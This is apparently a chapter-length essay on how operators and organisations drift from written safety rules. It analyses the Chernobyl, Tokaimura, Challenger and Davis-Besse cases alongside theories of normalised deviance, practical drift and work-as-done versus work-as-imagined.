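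The low rod reserve broke an operating rule, but a breach is a violation only if it is intentional. INSAG thought that the operator probably knew the reserve was shrinking but not how low it was. If so, the most dangerous breach of the night was at least partly an error. The case for a deliberate violation is stronger for the previous morning, when the computer showed a reserve of 13.2 rods and the staff kept the reactor running for hours. The commission presumed that they did so knowingly. Dyatlov replies that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, so the true reserve was at least 15. The commission found that the morning's breach had no effect on the accident.

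Reason's description of Chernobyl as a "misvention", meaning a breach of a sound rule, therefore needs some correction. The rules allowed most of the steps by which the operators switched off safety systems, and none of those steps caused the explosion. The description fits the low power and the withdrawn rods better, but the rule about the reserve was hardly sound, because its stated reason was wrong and its limit was too low. After the accident the Soviet authorities redesigned the rods, put a numerical display of the reserve in the control room and raised the shutdown limit from 15 rods to 30.

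## The approved shortcuts behind the Tokaimura accident

The government-approved procedure would have prevented the accident at Tokaimura, Japan, on 30 September 1999, whereas at Chernobyl even a shutdown by the rules would probably have wrecked the reactor. But the company at Tokaimura, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining called JCO, had used a different procedure for years. JCO mainly processed uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent for ordinary power stations. (Enrichment is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.) A small separate building handled uranium enriched to as much as 20 per cent, chiefly for an experimental reactor called Joyo, and ran for about two months a year.

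### Two safeguards against a chain reaction

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Many escape through the surface of the material or get absorbed without splitting anything. The material is critical when just enough of the neutrons split other nuclei to sustain the reaction.

JCO relied on two safeguards against a chain reaction. The first was that most vessels in the building were so narrow that too many neutrons would escape to sustain one, however much uranium went in. The second was a mass limit of 2.4 kg of uranium per batch at enrichments between 16 and 20 per cent. The precipitation tank, where ammonia turned dissolved uranium into a solid, was wide. According to Fujino's *もうひとつの連鎖反応* ("Another Chain Reaction", 2002), the designers left it that way because the quality of the powder depended on how the crystals formed. Only the mass limit,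 an administrative control, protected this tank, and nothing physically prevented a worker from pouring in a second batch.

During the licensing review in 1984, an adviser worried that the work might one day become routine, with one person doing it and nobody keeping the checks on the tank. An examiner at the Science and Technology Agency, the regulator, suggested applying the one-batch limit to the whole process. He expected this to slow the work considerably but thought it would satisfy the adviser. Kenzo Koshijima, who was head of the plant at the time of the accident, later testified that staff could not strictly keep to the limit. Another witness explained that uranium lodged in the pipework, so three or four batches had to go in before one came out.

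Fujino warns that testimony of this kind favours the defence, because the prosecution submitted most of its evidence in writing and observers could not read it. But he quotes a study of the operating records by Tanabe and Yamaguchi, who found that staff had routinely stored several batches together from early on. They concluded that managers knew this exceeded the licensed limit and allowed it because they thought the narrow vessels made it safe.

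### Three versions of the job

The job in September 1999 was to dissolve uranium oxide powder in nitric acid and deliver the solution. The customer wanted uniform lots of about 40 litres, each containing 14.5 kg of uranium. Each lot took six batches of 2.4 kg, so staff had to blend batches that the licence required them to keep separate. In the early years they did this by filling ten small bottles, then filling each of ten others with a tenth of every original bottle, which was slow and tedious.

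| | Procedure approved in 1984 | Company manual of 1996 | Work on 29 and 30 September 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolving the powder | Dissolution tank | Steel bucket | Steel bucket |
| Collecting the solution | Narrow storage columns | Narrow storage columns | Wide precipitation tank |
| Uranium in one place | One batch, 2.4 kg | Six or seven batches, about 15 kg | Seven batches, about 16.6 kg |
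| Safeguards remaining | Shape and mass limit | Shape | Neither |

The buckets, the best-known detail of the accident, did not cause it. The manual's more serious change was to let staff collect six or seven batches in the storage columns, which left the shape of the columns as the only safeguard. The approved procedure for this job was to fill the delivery bottles straight from the columns, without using the precipitation tank.

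It is uncertain when staff began using buckets instead of the dissolution tank. *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-mura, Japan* (Richardson, 2000), in which the US Energy Secretary passed on the findings of three American specialists who visited the site within three weeks of the accident, dates the change to 1986. *The Tokaï Mura Criticality Accident* (2001), from the French atomic energy commission's magazine Clefs CEA, gives 1993. The official Japanese inquiry, quoted by Fujino, found that staff still used the tank in 1986 and 1987 and were using buckets from 1992. The later dates seem more likely, since JCO first delivered this product as a solution in 1986 and the visitors may have confused the two events. Using buckets saved staff two or three days of cleaning the tank, which they also used for impure uranium.

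JCO added the bucket method to its written procedure in November 1996, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2000) found that JCO's manufacturing and quality assurance divisions had approved the new procedure without the safety management division. Nuclear Engineering International reported soon after the accident that a production manager and a managing director had approved it. According to Clefs CEA, the company's safety group approved the buckets, but the NRC's account has more support. The licence required a safety committee to review such changes, and Richardson's delegation heard that nobody could find a record of a review. The official inquiry, summarised in the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999),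 also found that JCO did not require the head of safety management to approve changes to its manuals.

Nobody disputes that JCO kept the change from the regulator. Company spokesmen told the press that the company had not submitted the change because it knew the regulator would reject it. The managers who made that decision therefore knew they were departing from the licence, even if the workers who followed the manual did not.

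The last change, made in 1999 and not in the manual, was to use the precipitation tank instead of the storage columns. The columns emptied through a tap about 10 cm above the floor, which made it awkward to fill bottles. The tank was easier to empty and had a mechanical stirrer. It is unclear how far up the company any approval went. The NRC describes the operators as departing further from the procedure and could not tell whether senior managers knew. According to Clefs CEA, the supervisor first asked a production engineer, who saw no need to consult the safety staff. JCO's rules made that consultation optional. If this is right, the workers had some internal approval, though from someone with no authority to change the licence.

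### Why the seventh batch was enough

On 29 September two workers dissolved four batches, one at a time, and poured each through a funnel into the precipitation tank. They added two more the next morning. At about 10:35, while they were pouring the seventh, there was a blue flash and the radiation alarms sounded.

Seven batches of 2.4 kg make 16.8 kg, and the Nuclear Safety Commission put the actual amount at about 16.6 kg. At an enrichment of 18.8 per cent, the uranium-235 came to:

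16.6 kg × 0.188 = 3.1 kg, against a permitted 2.4 kg × 0.188 = 0.45 kg

The workers exceeded the mass limit with the second batch, but nothing happened until the seventh. They were used to uranium of up to 5 per cent enrichment, for which the limit was 16 kg. Clefs CEA suggests that they carried this experience over to the new material. Compared with that limit, 16.6 kg would have looked close to normal, but it contained nearly four times as much uranium-235 as the same weight of their usual material.

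The width of the tank kept neutrons in the solution. The tank was 45 cm across, so 40 litres formed a squat cylinder about 25 cm deep. In a hypothetical column 15 cm across, the same solution would stand more than two metres high, and no neutron would start more than 7.5 cm from the side. Many more neutrons would escape before they could split a nucleus.

The water jacket surrounded the lower half of the tank, and therefore nearly all the solution, to carry away the heat of the chemical process. The water also reflected some escaping neutrons back into the solution. According to Clefs CEA, 16.6 kg would not have become critical without the jacket.

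The reaction lasted about 20 hours. Heat and bubbles thinned the solution and weakened the reaction, which picked up again as the solution cooled. In the early hours of 1 October, JCO employees took turns working on the cooling pipes outside the building. They finally broke a pipe and blew the water out with argon gas, and the reaction stopped at about 06:15.

### The victims and the verdict

Doctors and investigators measured the three workers' exposure in gray equivalents, a unit of absorbed dose that accounts for the extra damage neutrons do. The man holding the funnel received about 16 to 20 gray equivalents, the man pouring 6 to 10, and their colleague a few metres away 1 to 4.5. A dose of 8 to 10 is fatal regardless of treatment. The first man died on 21 December 1999, the second died about seven months after the accident, and the third survived.

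More than four hours after the reaction began, the mayor of Tokaimura asked 161 people living within 350 metres of the plant to leave, without advice from the national or prefectural government. The authorities later told about 310,000 people within 10 km to stay indoors. *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reports that 119 people received more than 1 millisievert and gives figures of 21 and 24 millisieverts for the most exposed member of the public. The annual limit for nuclear workers was 50 millisieverts.

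The regulator revoked JCO's licence in 2000. When the trial began in April 2001, six employees, including the surviving worker, admitted negligence resulting in death, and the company admitted breaking the nuclear regulation law, according to The Japan Times' *JCO employees open trial with guilty pleas* (2001). On 3 March 2003 the Mito District Court sentenced Koshijima to three years in prison, suspended for five, and fined him 500,000 yen. The others received suspended sentences of two to three years, and JCO was fined 1 million yen. The defence had partly blamed the regulator's poor inspections and the customer's demands, but the court dismissed the argument about inspections, according to The Japan Times' *Six JCO employees sentenced over fatal '99 nuclear accident* (2003).

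### An accident that was "not credible"

The regulator's own decisions left it little chance of discovering the shortcuts. JCO's licence application included an analysis concluding that a criticality accident was not credible, and the Science and Technology Agency reviewed the analysis and agreed. The NRC quotes the finding that there was "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence due to malfunction and other failures". Richardson's delegation examined the plant's design and thought this conclusion must have depended heavily on workers keeping to procedures and limits.

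That conclusion had other consequences. The regulator did not require a criticality alarm. The alarms that sounded on 30 September detected gamma radiation, and JCO had no neutron monitors to show directly that the reaction was continuing. Neutron measurements at the site boundary began only after 17:00. There was also no emergency plan for a criticality accident, which helps explain why the neighbours stayed for so long.

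Before a new programme of monthly patrols began, inspectors had visited JCO seven times since it received its licence, most recently in 1992. The patrols went to the conversion building twice in 1998 and 1999, but it was idle both times. After a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear plant in 1997, the regulator considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because the company had reported no incidents. A company that hid its departures from procedure could therefore avoid the inspections that might have exposed them.

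The workers knew little about the danger. JCO officials told the delegation that staff learned the mass limits but not the consequences of criticality. Two of the three had never done this job before, and the third had only a few months' experience of it. The NRC thought the workers most likely would not have taken the shortcut if they had understood what it could do. Because they misjudged the hazard, the breach was partly what Reason calls a "misvention".

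In August 1992, the deputy head of JCO's Tokai plant wrote a confidential memorandum, part of which Fujino reproduces, about the risk of a criticality accident. The deputy head thought an accident was unlikely but predicted that if one happened, workers would be exposed to radiation and the company would lose its licence and go out of business. Four years later, JCO changed its manual to allow buckets and multiple batches.

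A calculation with invented numbers shows how an analysis that assumes compliance can miss such an accident. Suppose a worker who is trying to keep to one batch adds another by mistake 1 time in 1,000. Seven batches in the tank would require six such mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the probability is 1 in a billion billion, which any analyst would call incredible. But the workers at Tokaimura added every extra batch as part of a single plan to collect the whole lot in the tank. If staff adopt such a plan on 1 job in 100, the probability of the accident is roughly 1 in 100 per job. The first calculation omits this risk, however carefully the analyst estimated the rate of mistakes.

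Officials at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute asked the American visitors, "To what extent must one be prepared for workers not following any rules?" The question slightly misdescribes what happened, since the workers dissolved each batch separately in the permitted amount before combining them. The delegation answered that workers should understand why the limits matter. Such understanding might well have saved the three workers, but it would not restrain people who understand a hazard and think they can manage it, as JCO's managers apparently did when they stored several batches in the columns.

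The delegation also recommended that an analysis should not call criticality incredible if that conclusion relies significantly on what workers do. The Nuclear Safety Commission likewise wanted licensing reviews to consider how staff might depart from the assumed conditions, and to require designs that guard against such departures. It proposed limiting the volume of such vessels as well as the mass of uranium in them. At the concentration JCO was making, 370 grams per litre, one batch fills about 6.5 litres, while the precipitation tank could hold nearly 100 litres.

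## Production pressure and gradual drift from written rules

JCO's staff moved away from their licence over several years, with each change starting from what they were already doing. Researchers have described similar gradual movement in other organisations. They often trace it to production pressure, meaning demands of schedule, cost or output that make compliance harder for the person doing the work.

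At the invented plant, operators have nineteen minutes to spare if they set off at once. After several false alarms, one of them waits five minutes before setting off. The alarm clears, and the operator has saved a walk. Soon everyone on the shift waits five minutes, and new staff learn this as the way to do the job. Then somebody waits ten minutes, which is ten longer than the procedure allows but only five longer than usual. After two more five-minute increases, the wait is twenty minutes and the operator can no longer open the valve in time, although nobody decided to give up the whole margin.

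Production pressure makes each step away from the written rules more tempting. A manager may ask why the reserve water spoiled a batch but never how long the operator waited.

Waiting could not have done any harm in these cases because the alarms were false. The operators still take each uneventful wait as evidence that waiting is safe, although they have learned only how reliable the alarm is, not what happens when the pump really stops.

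### What a clean record proves

A clean record is weak evidence even when every use of a shortcut carries a real risk. Suppose a departure causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. The chance that 100 uses pass without an accident is:

0.999^100 = 0.905

About nine in ten groups that adopt this departure will therefore have a perfect record after 100 uses. If someone initially thought the departure was equally likely to be completely safe or to carry this risk, seeing a perfect record should lower their estimate of the chance that it carries the risk from 50 to 47.5 per cent.

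A hundred uses without an accident are evidence that a practice is not very dangerous. If the chance of an accident were 3 in 100 per use, such a run would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence requires about 3,000 accident-free uses, or 300 years for an operator who answers ten alarms a year.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a practice that has worked a hundred times in mild weather may fail the first time it is used in the cold.

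### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The term describes how a group comes to accept as normal a departure that has so far done no harm. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets, so hot gas escaped and caused the fuel tank to explode.

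Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns would have been 38 per cent. The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk than the safe returns, because they showed that the joints were not working as they should.

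Vaughan expected to find misconduct. She studied the three most controversial rule violations that the official inquiry had identified. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says they turned out to be "completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, the inquiry had treated NASA's waivers as reckless decisions to ignore requirements, but NASA had a formal process for granting them. Engineers had analysed the damage to the seals and concluded that it was safe to fly. Each successful mission seemed to confirm this, and they gradually accepted more erosion. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake.

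She adds two other causes. Managers and engineers both regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. Information also lost detail as it moved up the hierarchy, so senior people did not see what the engineers saw.

On the evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, advised NASA not to launch, which it had never done before. NASA's specialists objected that the company had used the same data to support earlier launches, and that gas had also got past an O-ring on a 75°F (24°C) day. Morton Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement. The engineers' task was harder because damage had been accepted before, so they had to explain why this flight was different.

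If Vaughan is right, an organisation can drift towards an accident without violating its rules. Most of NASA's drift took place within its procedures, and an auditor looking for broken rules would have found properly approved waivers. Her account does not show that everyone was blameless. Some critics thought that Morton Thiokol's managers were worried about a new contract. Allan McDonald, the company's most senior representative at the launch site, later described untruthful behaviour after the accident, though that does not show that people had knowingly broken the rules before it.

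### Rasmussen's boundaries

Vaughan explains how people came to believe that a risk was acceptable, while Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) explains why work tends to become more dangerous whatever people believe. He based his model on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

Rasmussen treats the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from financial failure. Staff try to save effort, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary. Small daily variations, such as a missing tool or an absent colleague, lead people to try different methods and discover which are easier. If the work crosses the safety boundary and nobody can reverse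 the step, an accident may follow.

People may not notice that they are getting close to an accident, because hazardous plants have several layers of protection. Suppose staff make one dangerous slip a month, and two teams independently check the work, each catching 99 slips in 100. Both teams will miss the same slip, causing an accident, about once in 830 years. If one team quietly stops checking, accidents become a hundred times more frequent, about one every eight years, but there is still an 89 per cent chance that the first year will pass without one. If the second team also stops, trusting the first, the next slip will cause an accident. Whether one team can safely skip its check depends on what the other team is doing.

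Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and harbour had all made decisions that reduced its safety. Each was trying to save money or time in one part of the operation, and none could easily see the combined effect.

His other examples vary in quality. He lists Chernobyl among accidents that followed a gradual migration under cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", but that description fits a Soviet state power station poorly. The staff there also did not know where the safety boundary was.

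Rasmussen doubts some common remedies because of this model. A larger safety margin may not last, because people adapt to it and use it up. A safety campaign counters the pressure to save money and effort only while it lasts. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. At the invented plant, this might mean a control room clock that counts down the minutes until the liquid boils, and drills in which the operator starts late.

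### Snook's practical drift

Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied an accident in which nobody was trying to save money. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots were under the control of a US Air Force radar aircraft and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

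Snook's explanation in *Friendly Fire* is "practical drift", which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The book covers individuals, groups and whole organisations, and how units that depended on one another failed to coordinate. An adjustment that suits one unit can be dangerous if another unit still expects the first to follow the written procedure.

Snook's drift is closer to violation than Vaughan's because he measures it against the written procedure. But it need not consist of violations, since newcomers may learn the local practice without learning the rule. The three accounts also call for different evidence. An investigator following Vaughan would read waivers and risk assessments, one following Rasmussen would look at budgets and workloads, and one following Snook would watch people work and compare what they do with the manual.

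The same accident can support a different theory. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey examine the shootdown as a case of inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. Their account is compatible with drift, but it focuses less on how practice changed than on what should have limited those changes.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

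The clearest nuclear parallel is the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004), written by auditors for the US Congress, describes the damage found there in 2002 as the most serious safety issue for the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Control rods entered the reactor through nozzles in the vessel head, the thick steel lid. If a nozzle cracked, water could leak out and leave acid on the head, where it might corrode the steel. On 5 March 2002, a nozzle tipped sideways as workers withdrew the machine they had used to repair it. A cavity next to the nozzle went through all 17 cm of the head's carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to contain the high-pressure water, still held it back.

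NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes more than a decade of deferred work. In 1990, plant staff proposed cutting large access openings in the structure on top of the head. Without the openings, staff had to push cameras and cleaning tools through small drain holes, and an engineer later estimated that they could inspect only 50 to 60 per cent of the surface. The company cancelled the proposal in 1992, partly because staff had cleaned the head successfully at the last three outages. Three successes are weak evidence, since a method that fails one time in five will work three times in a row about half the time. Staff proposed the openings again in 1994, and the company deferred them at least 11 times, mainly because of cost.

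The company also put off repairs to leaking joints above the head, although it had promised the NRC to repair every such leak it found. Staff were used to attributing the acid below to these leaks, and they continued to do so in 1996 and 1998, when the amount of acid was growing but the joints were leaking little or not at all.

A plant procedure required staff to remove acid deposits and check for corrosion, but after the 1996, 1998 and 2000 outages they restarted the reactor with deposits still on its head. In 2000, the people inspecting the head were astonished by what they called "mountains" of deposits. The cleaning equipment was removed after a day without the engineer in charge being consulted, and the head was reinstalled on schedule. Quality auditors, who had read the paperwork but not looked at the head, praised the cleaning as thorough.

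Staff became used to dealing with the symptoms. Between November 1998 and early 2002, they cleaned acid off the air coolers inside the containment building 28 times while the reactor was running. They had previously changed the filters on the radiation monitors once a month, but now they sometimes had to do it every day. One engineer started planning the next cooler cleaning as soon as the last one finished. Some of these adjustments had official approval. In 1999, for example, the NRC agreed to relax a rule under which clogged monitors could force a shutdown. Davis-Besse combined drift within the rules, as at NASA, with plain departures from procedure.

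Production pressure contributed a good deal to this. Between 1991 and 2001, the engineering staff fell from 218 to 123, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation. One manager said the schedule had influenced the decision not to clean the head completely in 2000.

But staff also believed that acid on such a hot surface would stay dry and do little damage. Tests had shown that wet acid from a leaking nozzle could corrode steel at about 10 cm a year. At that rate it would go through the head in about 20 months, less than the two years between refuelling outages. Managers might have found the money for the openings if they had been better informed, or questioned the belief if they had been under less pressure.

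The plant had already had a corrosion problem in 1998, when acid completely dissolved one nut on a valve and 93 per cent of another. In response, the company taught staff that red or brown deposits are a sign of corroding steel, and tested them on it. Some of those who took the training later failed to recognise what such deposits on the reactor head meant.

### What the regulator found about itself

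The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the agency shared responsibility for it. In 1993, the NRC had accepted the industry's assurance that inspections would reveal acid damage in time, without checking how well plants did them. Some NRC staff knew about the corrosion tests, but the results did not circulate widely. The NRC's senior inspector at the plant learned of the acid on the head in 2000 but neither told his supervisor nor investigated. Regional managers were busy with other plants and considered Davis-Besse a good performer. Bell (2004) notes in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that an NRC memorandum called the agency's oversight during that outage "an institutional failure".

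The NRC was less willing to accept criticism of its decision on when to shut down the reactor. In August 2001, it had asked the plants most at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then accepted 16 February 2002 as a compromise. The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, found that a desire to reduce the owner's costs had largely driven the delay.

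In a letter published by the NRC (2003), its chairman called most of Bell's findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out that the original request allowed plants to justify a later date, that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted. He dismissed the criticism as "Monday-morning quarterbacking" because the staff had not known about the corrosion, but he accepted that they should have documented their reasons sooner.

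This is a fair defence of the judgement about cracks, although the chairman also used hindsight when he cited the later inspection to support it. It is a weaker excuse for the NRC's ignorance of the corrosion, because its own inspectors had known about signs of a leak for years.

### Recognising drift in advance

Hindsight is a problem for all three accounts of drift. After an accident, an investigator can pick out the decisions that led to it and arrange them in a sequence. Vaughan makes this point about Challenger, where outsiders saw the damaged seals as a clear warning but insiders had received mixed signals over many flights. The best protection is evidence that people recorded before they knew the outcome. The Davis-Besse record contains plenty of it, including the 1990 request for openings and the videotapes of the deposits.

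Drift that leads to an accident can look the same beforehand as successful adaptation. Rasmussen accepts that operators' violations often make sense given their workload, and that companies succeed commercially by working near the limits of accepted practice. Snook himself heads part of his conclusion "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" Investigators mostly study departures that ended badly, and drift may be common before accidents without reliably predicting them. Suppose 1,000 workplaces adopt a shortcut, and 20 of them later have an accident because of it. Investigators will find drift in all 20, but a workplace that adopts the shortcut has only a 2 per cent chance of such an accident.

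In 1996 Vaughan warned that NASA was again cutting budgets and giving priority to production, and in 2003 the agency lost the shuttle Columbia. But she gave neither a date nor a probability, so almost any later accident would have seemed to confirm her warning.

The models do not give a rate either. Rasmussen's arrows show which way work is likely to move, but not how fast it will move or how far it is from the boundary, so an analyst cannot use them to calculate *q*, the chance that an operator decides not to open the valve in time. The 1996 survey questioned offshore workers only once, so it could not show whether their practice was changing.

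A plant can at least measure its own drift. At the invented plant, a computer could record the time between each alarm and the operator's departure for the valve. If the average rose from one minute to six over two years, the licensee would know that it had lost five of its nineteen minutes, even if no accident had occurred. The NRC's task force recommended something similar for leaks: the regulator would pay closer attention as leakage rose. It also wanted inspectors to assess the safety implications of modifications that a company keeps deferring.

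## Work as written and work as done

Work as imagined is the task as procedures and analysts describe it, and work as done is the task as people carry it out. Timing how long operators at the invented plant wait before they set off means comparing the two. They can drift apart over the years, but they may also differ from the first day if the person who wrote the procedure did not know the conditions at the plant.

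### From French ergonomics to Safety-II

In 1955 Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and Faverge, a statistician, published *L'analyse du travail* ("The Analysis of Work"), which became a foundation of ergonomics in the French-speaking world. According to an article excerpted on the website For Work / Against Work, they had found that aptitude tests did not match the characteristics of real jobs. Ombredane wanted to study both what workers do and how they do it.

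Later researchers distinguished the prescribed task from the worker's activity. *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, defines a task as a set of objectives, the means of achieving them, and constraints. The activity is whatever the worker does and uses to get the work done. It differs from the prescription because people have different methods, conditions change, and planners do not always know what the conditions will be. In one study, engineers and operators each started up a power station. The operators misunderstood some of the links between the plant's variables but did almost as well as the engineers, partly because they checked more readings, more often.

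French researchers long treated prescribed work and real work as opposites. Daniellou notes that they did not fully develop the idea that the prescription is part of the real work until much later. An operator who waits five minutes after an alarm still knows that the procedure is to go at once, and may hurry because of it.

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel made the distinction between work as imagined and work as done central to resilience engineering, which studies how organisations keep working when conditions change. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams say both concepts were borrowed from ergonomics. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite applied them to health care in *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2015). They define Safety-I as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II as the ability to make as many things as possible go right under varying conditions. They argue that if a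 task fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers study the failure and ignore the 9,999 successes.

### The argument against relying on compliance

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Procedures are always incomplete.
2. People adjust what they do in order to get the work done.
3. The same adjustments produce both successes and failures.
4. Compliance alone therefore does not secure safety.

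The first premise is easy to accept for a hospital. Hollnagel and colleagues note that an emergency doctor who read and applied a fifty-page guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. They also concede that the need for adjustment is small in "tractable and well-engineered systems", such as aviation and manufacturing. Opening one valve after one alarm seems closer to these systems than to emergency medicine. The premise is more plausible for a nuclear plant during maintenance or when several faults occur together.

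Nuclear procedures can be poor. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason says that nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry could be traced to bad procedures, but he cites no study for the figure. He includes among bad procedures those that staff did not know about, which may have been complete and correct.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Air traffic controllers, for example, change their methods as traffic increases, apparently to keep their workload manageable while still meeting the requirements of the job. When British railway workers "worked to rule", rigidly following every regulation in protest, trains ended the day scattered around the country, which showed how much a timetable can depend on adjustment. But the workers also took breaks they did not usually claim, so some of the disruption came from the loss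 of goodwill.

The third premise fits the operator who waits, since the same habit saves the contents of the tank when the alarm is false and uses up the margin when it is real. But some failures, such as turning the wrong one of two similar valves, are not adjustments, and some adjustments are riskier than others. At Tokaimura, the same wish to save effort may have led staff to use first the narrow columns and then the wide tank, but anyone who understood criticality could have said beforehand that the wide tank was more dangerous.

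The conclusion is true, and Chernobyl supports it. Hollnagel and colleagues go further and write that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". That claim does not follow from the premises. The mass limit at Tokaimura constrained normal work, and keeping to it would have prevented the accident.

In slides from the same period, Hollnagel (2013) argues that constraining variability to remove failures also removes successful work. Strict rules do have this drawback, but they may still be justified. Suppose a shortcut saves ten minutes and causes an accident once in 10,000 uses. Banning it adds about 1,700 hours of work for each accident prevented. That is probably too much work to prevent a broken gauge, but very little to prevent a chain reaction.

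### Efficiency and thoroughness

In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel attributes people's adjustments to the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Time and effort spent preparing for a task are not available for doing it. Nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, and a task needs at least a minimum of each to succeed. Hollnagel regards this trade-off as normal and says that people usually give up thoroughness for efficiency.

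Suppose the operator at the invented plant has 19 minutes to spare and three ways to confirm that the pump has stopped: reading a level gauge (4 minutes), checking a second thermometer (6 minutes) and visiting the pump room (12 minutes). Doing all three would take too long, at 22 minutes, but an operator who does none of them will ruin the contents of the tank at every false alarm. It is sensible to do one or two, and if the written procedure is only "confirm the alarm", the operator has to choose.

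The trade-off between speed and thoroughness depends on the equipment. If the licensee installs a reliable light showing whether the pump is running, the operator can confirm the alarm in seconds, which improves both.

The principle does little to explain accidents if people always make the trade-off, and Hollnagel says they make it "frequently – or always". His definition also predicts, more usefully, that people will favour thoroughness when safety is their main concern and efficiency when output is. An analyst could test this by comparing how crews respond to the same alarm on days with and without a delivery deadline.

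### Two models of rules

Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules in *Working to rule, or working safely?* (2013), and found two models of rules. In the first, experts design rules in advance as fixed and comprehensive limits on what fallible workers may do, and managers should suppress violations as bad behaviour. In the second, rules are local and changeable, skilled workers help to create them, and competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to the situation.

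When a supervisor finds that nobody follows step 6 of a procedure, the first model leads them to retrain or discipline the staff, and the second leads them to ask what is wrong with step 6. Either response can be a mistake. Retraining does not help if the step cannot be done as written, for example because a shackle is too short to reach. And a step that nobody follows may still be needed, since experienced workers may see no point in guarding against something they have never seen happen.

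Hale and Borys recommend combining the two models. One way is to fix a few limits and leave the method open. For example, the number of cans in a glovebox could be fixed, while staff could help decide the order in which they move the cans. This works only if people can recognise which rules are fixed, and the workers at Tokaimura had not learned why their mass limit mattered.

### How often people use procedures

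The best-known figures come from a survey by the consultant David Embrey that is now more than 25 years old. Reason says it covered 4,000 people at a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, citing a personal communication from 1999. In *CARMAN*, Embrey reports the same percentages but says that nearly 400 operators and managers received the questionnaire, and he refers to "companies" in the plural. Reason's 4,000 may be a slip.

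Respondents said they used procedures for 80 per cent of quality-critical tasks, 75 per cent of safety-critical tasks, 30 per cent of problem diagnosis and 10 per cent of routine work. (Reason gives the last figure for maintenance.) Even for tasks in which people were said to use procedures, only 58 per cent had them open while working. Embrey multiplies these figures to estimate that people had a procedure in front of them 43 per cent of the time for critical tasks, 17 per cent for diagnosis and 6 per cent for routine work. This assumes that the 58 per cent applies equally to every kind of task, but people may well be more likely to open the procedure for a dangerous one.

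Someone working without the document open may still be following the procedure from memory. Private notes are better evidence that people use methods other than the written ones. In the survey, 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers kept "black books" of their own instructions. HSE advises companies not to ignore or ban such notes as long as the methods in them are safe.

Respondents attributed departures from procedure to people's confidence as well as to bad documents. Seventy-two per cent agreed that people prefer to rely on their own skill and experience, and 70 per cent that people assume they know what the procedure contains. Only 21 per cent blamed inaccurate procedures, though 45 per cent said procedures were out of date.

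Nuclear control rooms may be different. Liao and Hildebrandt (2013) explain in *Empirical Insights on Operators' Procedure Following Behavior in Nuclear Power Plants* that operators should follow emergency procedures "strictly (but not blindly)". These procedures tell operators how to respond to the plant's symptoms, so they can restore safety functions without first diagnosing the fault. This should reduce the need for unaided diagnosis, a task for which Embrey's respondents seldom used procedures. But the requirement to follow procedures strictly does not give the rate at which operators do so.

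A Canadian nuclear conference paper, *Lessons Learned in Reviewing Processes Supporting Procedural Adherence*, says that staff are more likely to follow procedures they find useful and efficient. Its evidence comes from a book that Reason co-wrote, so it does not independently confirm his view.

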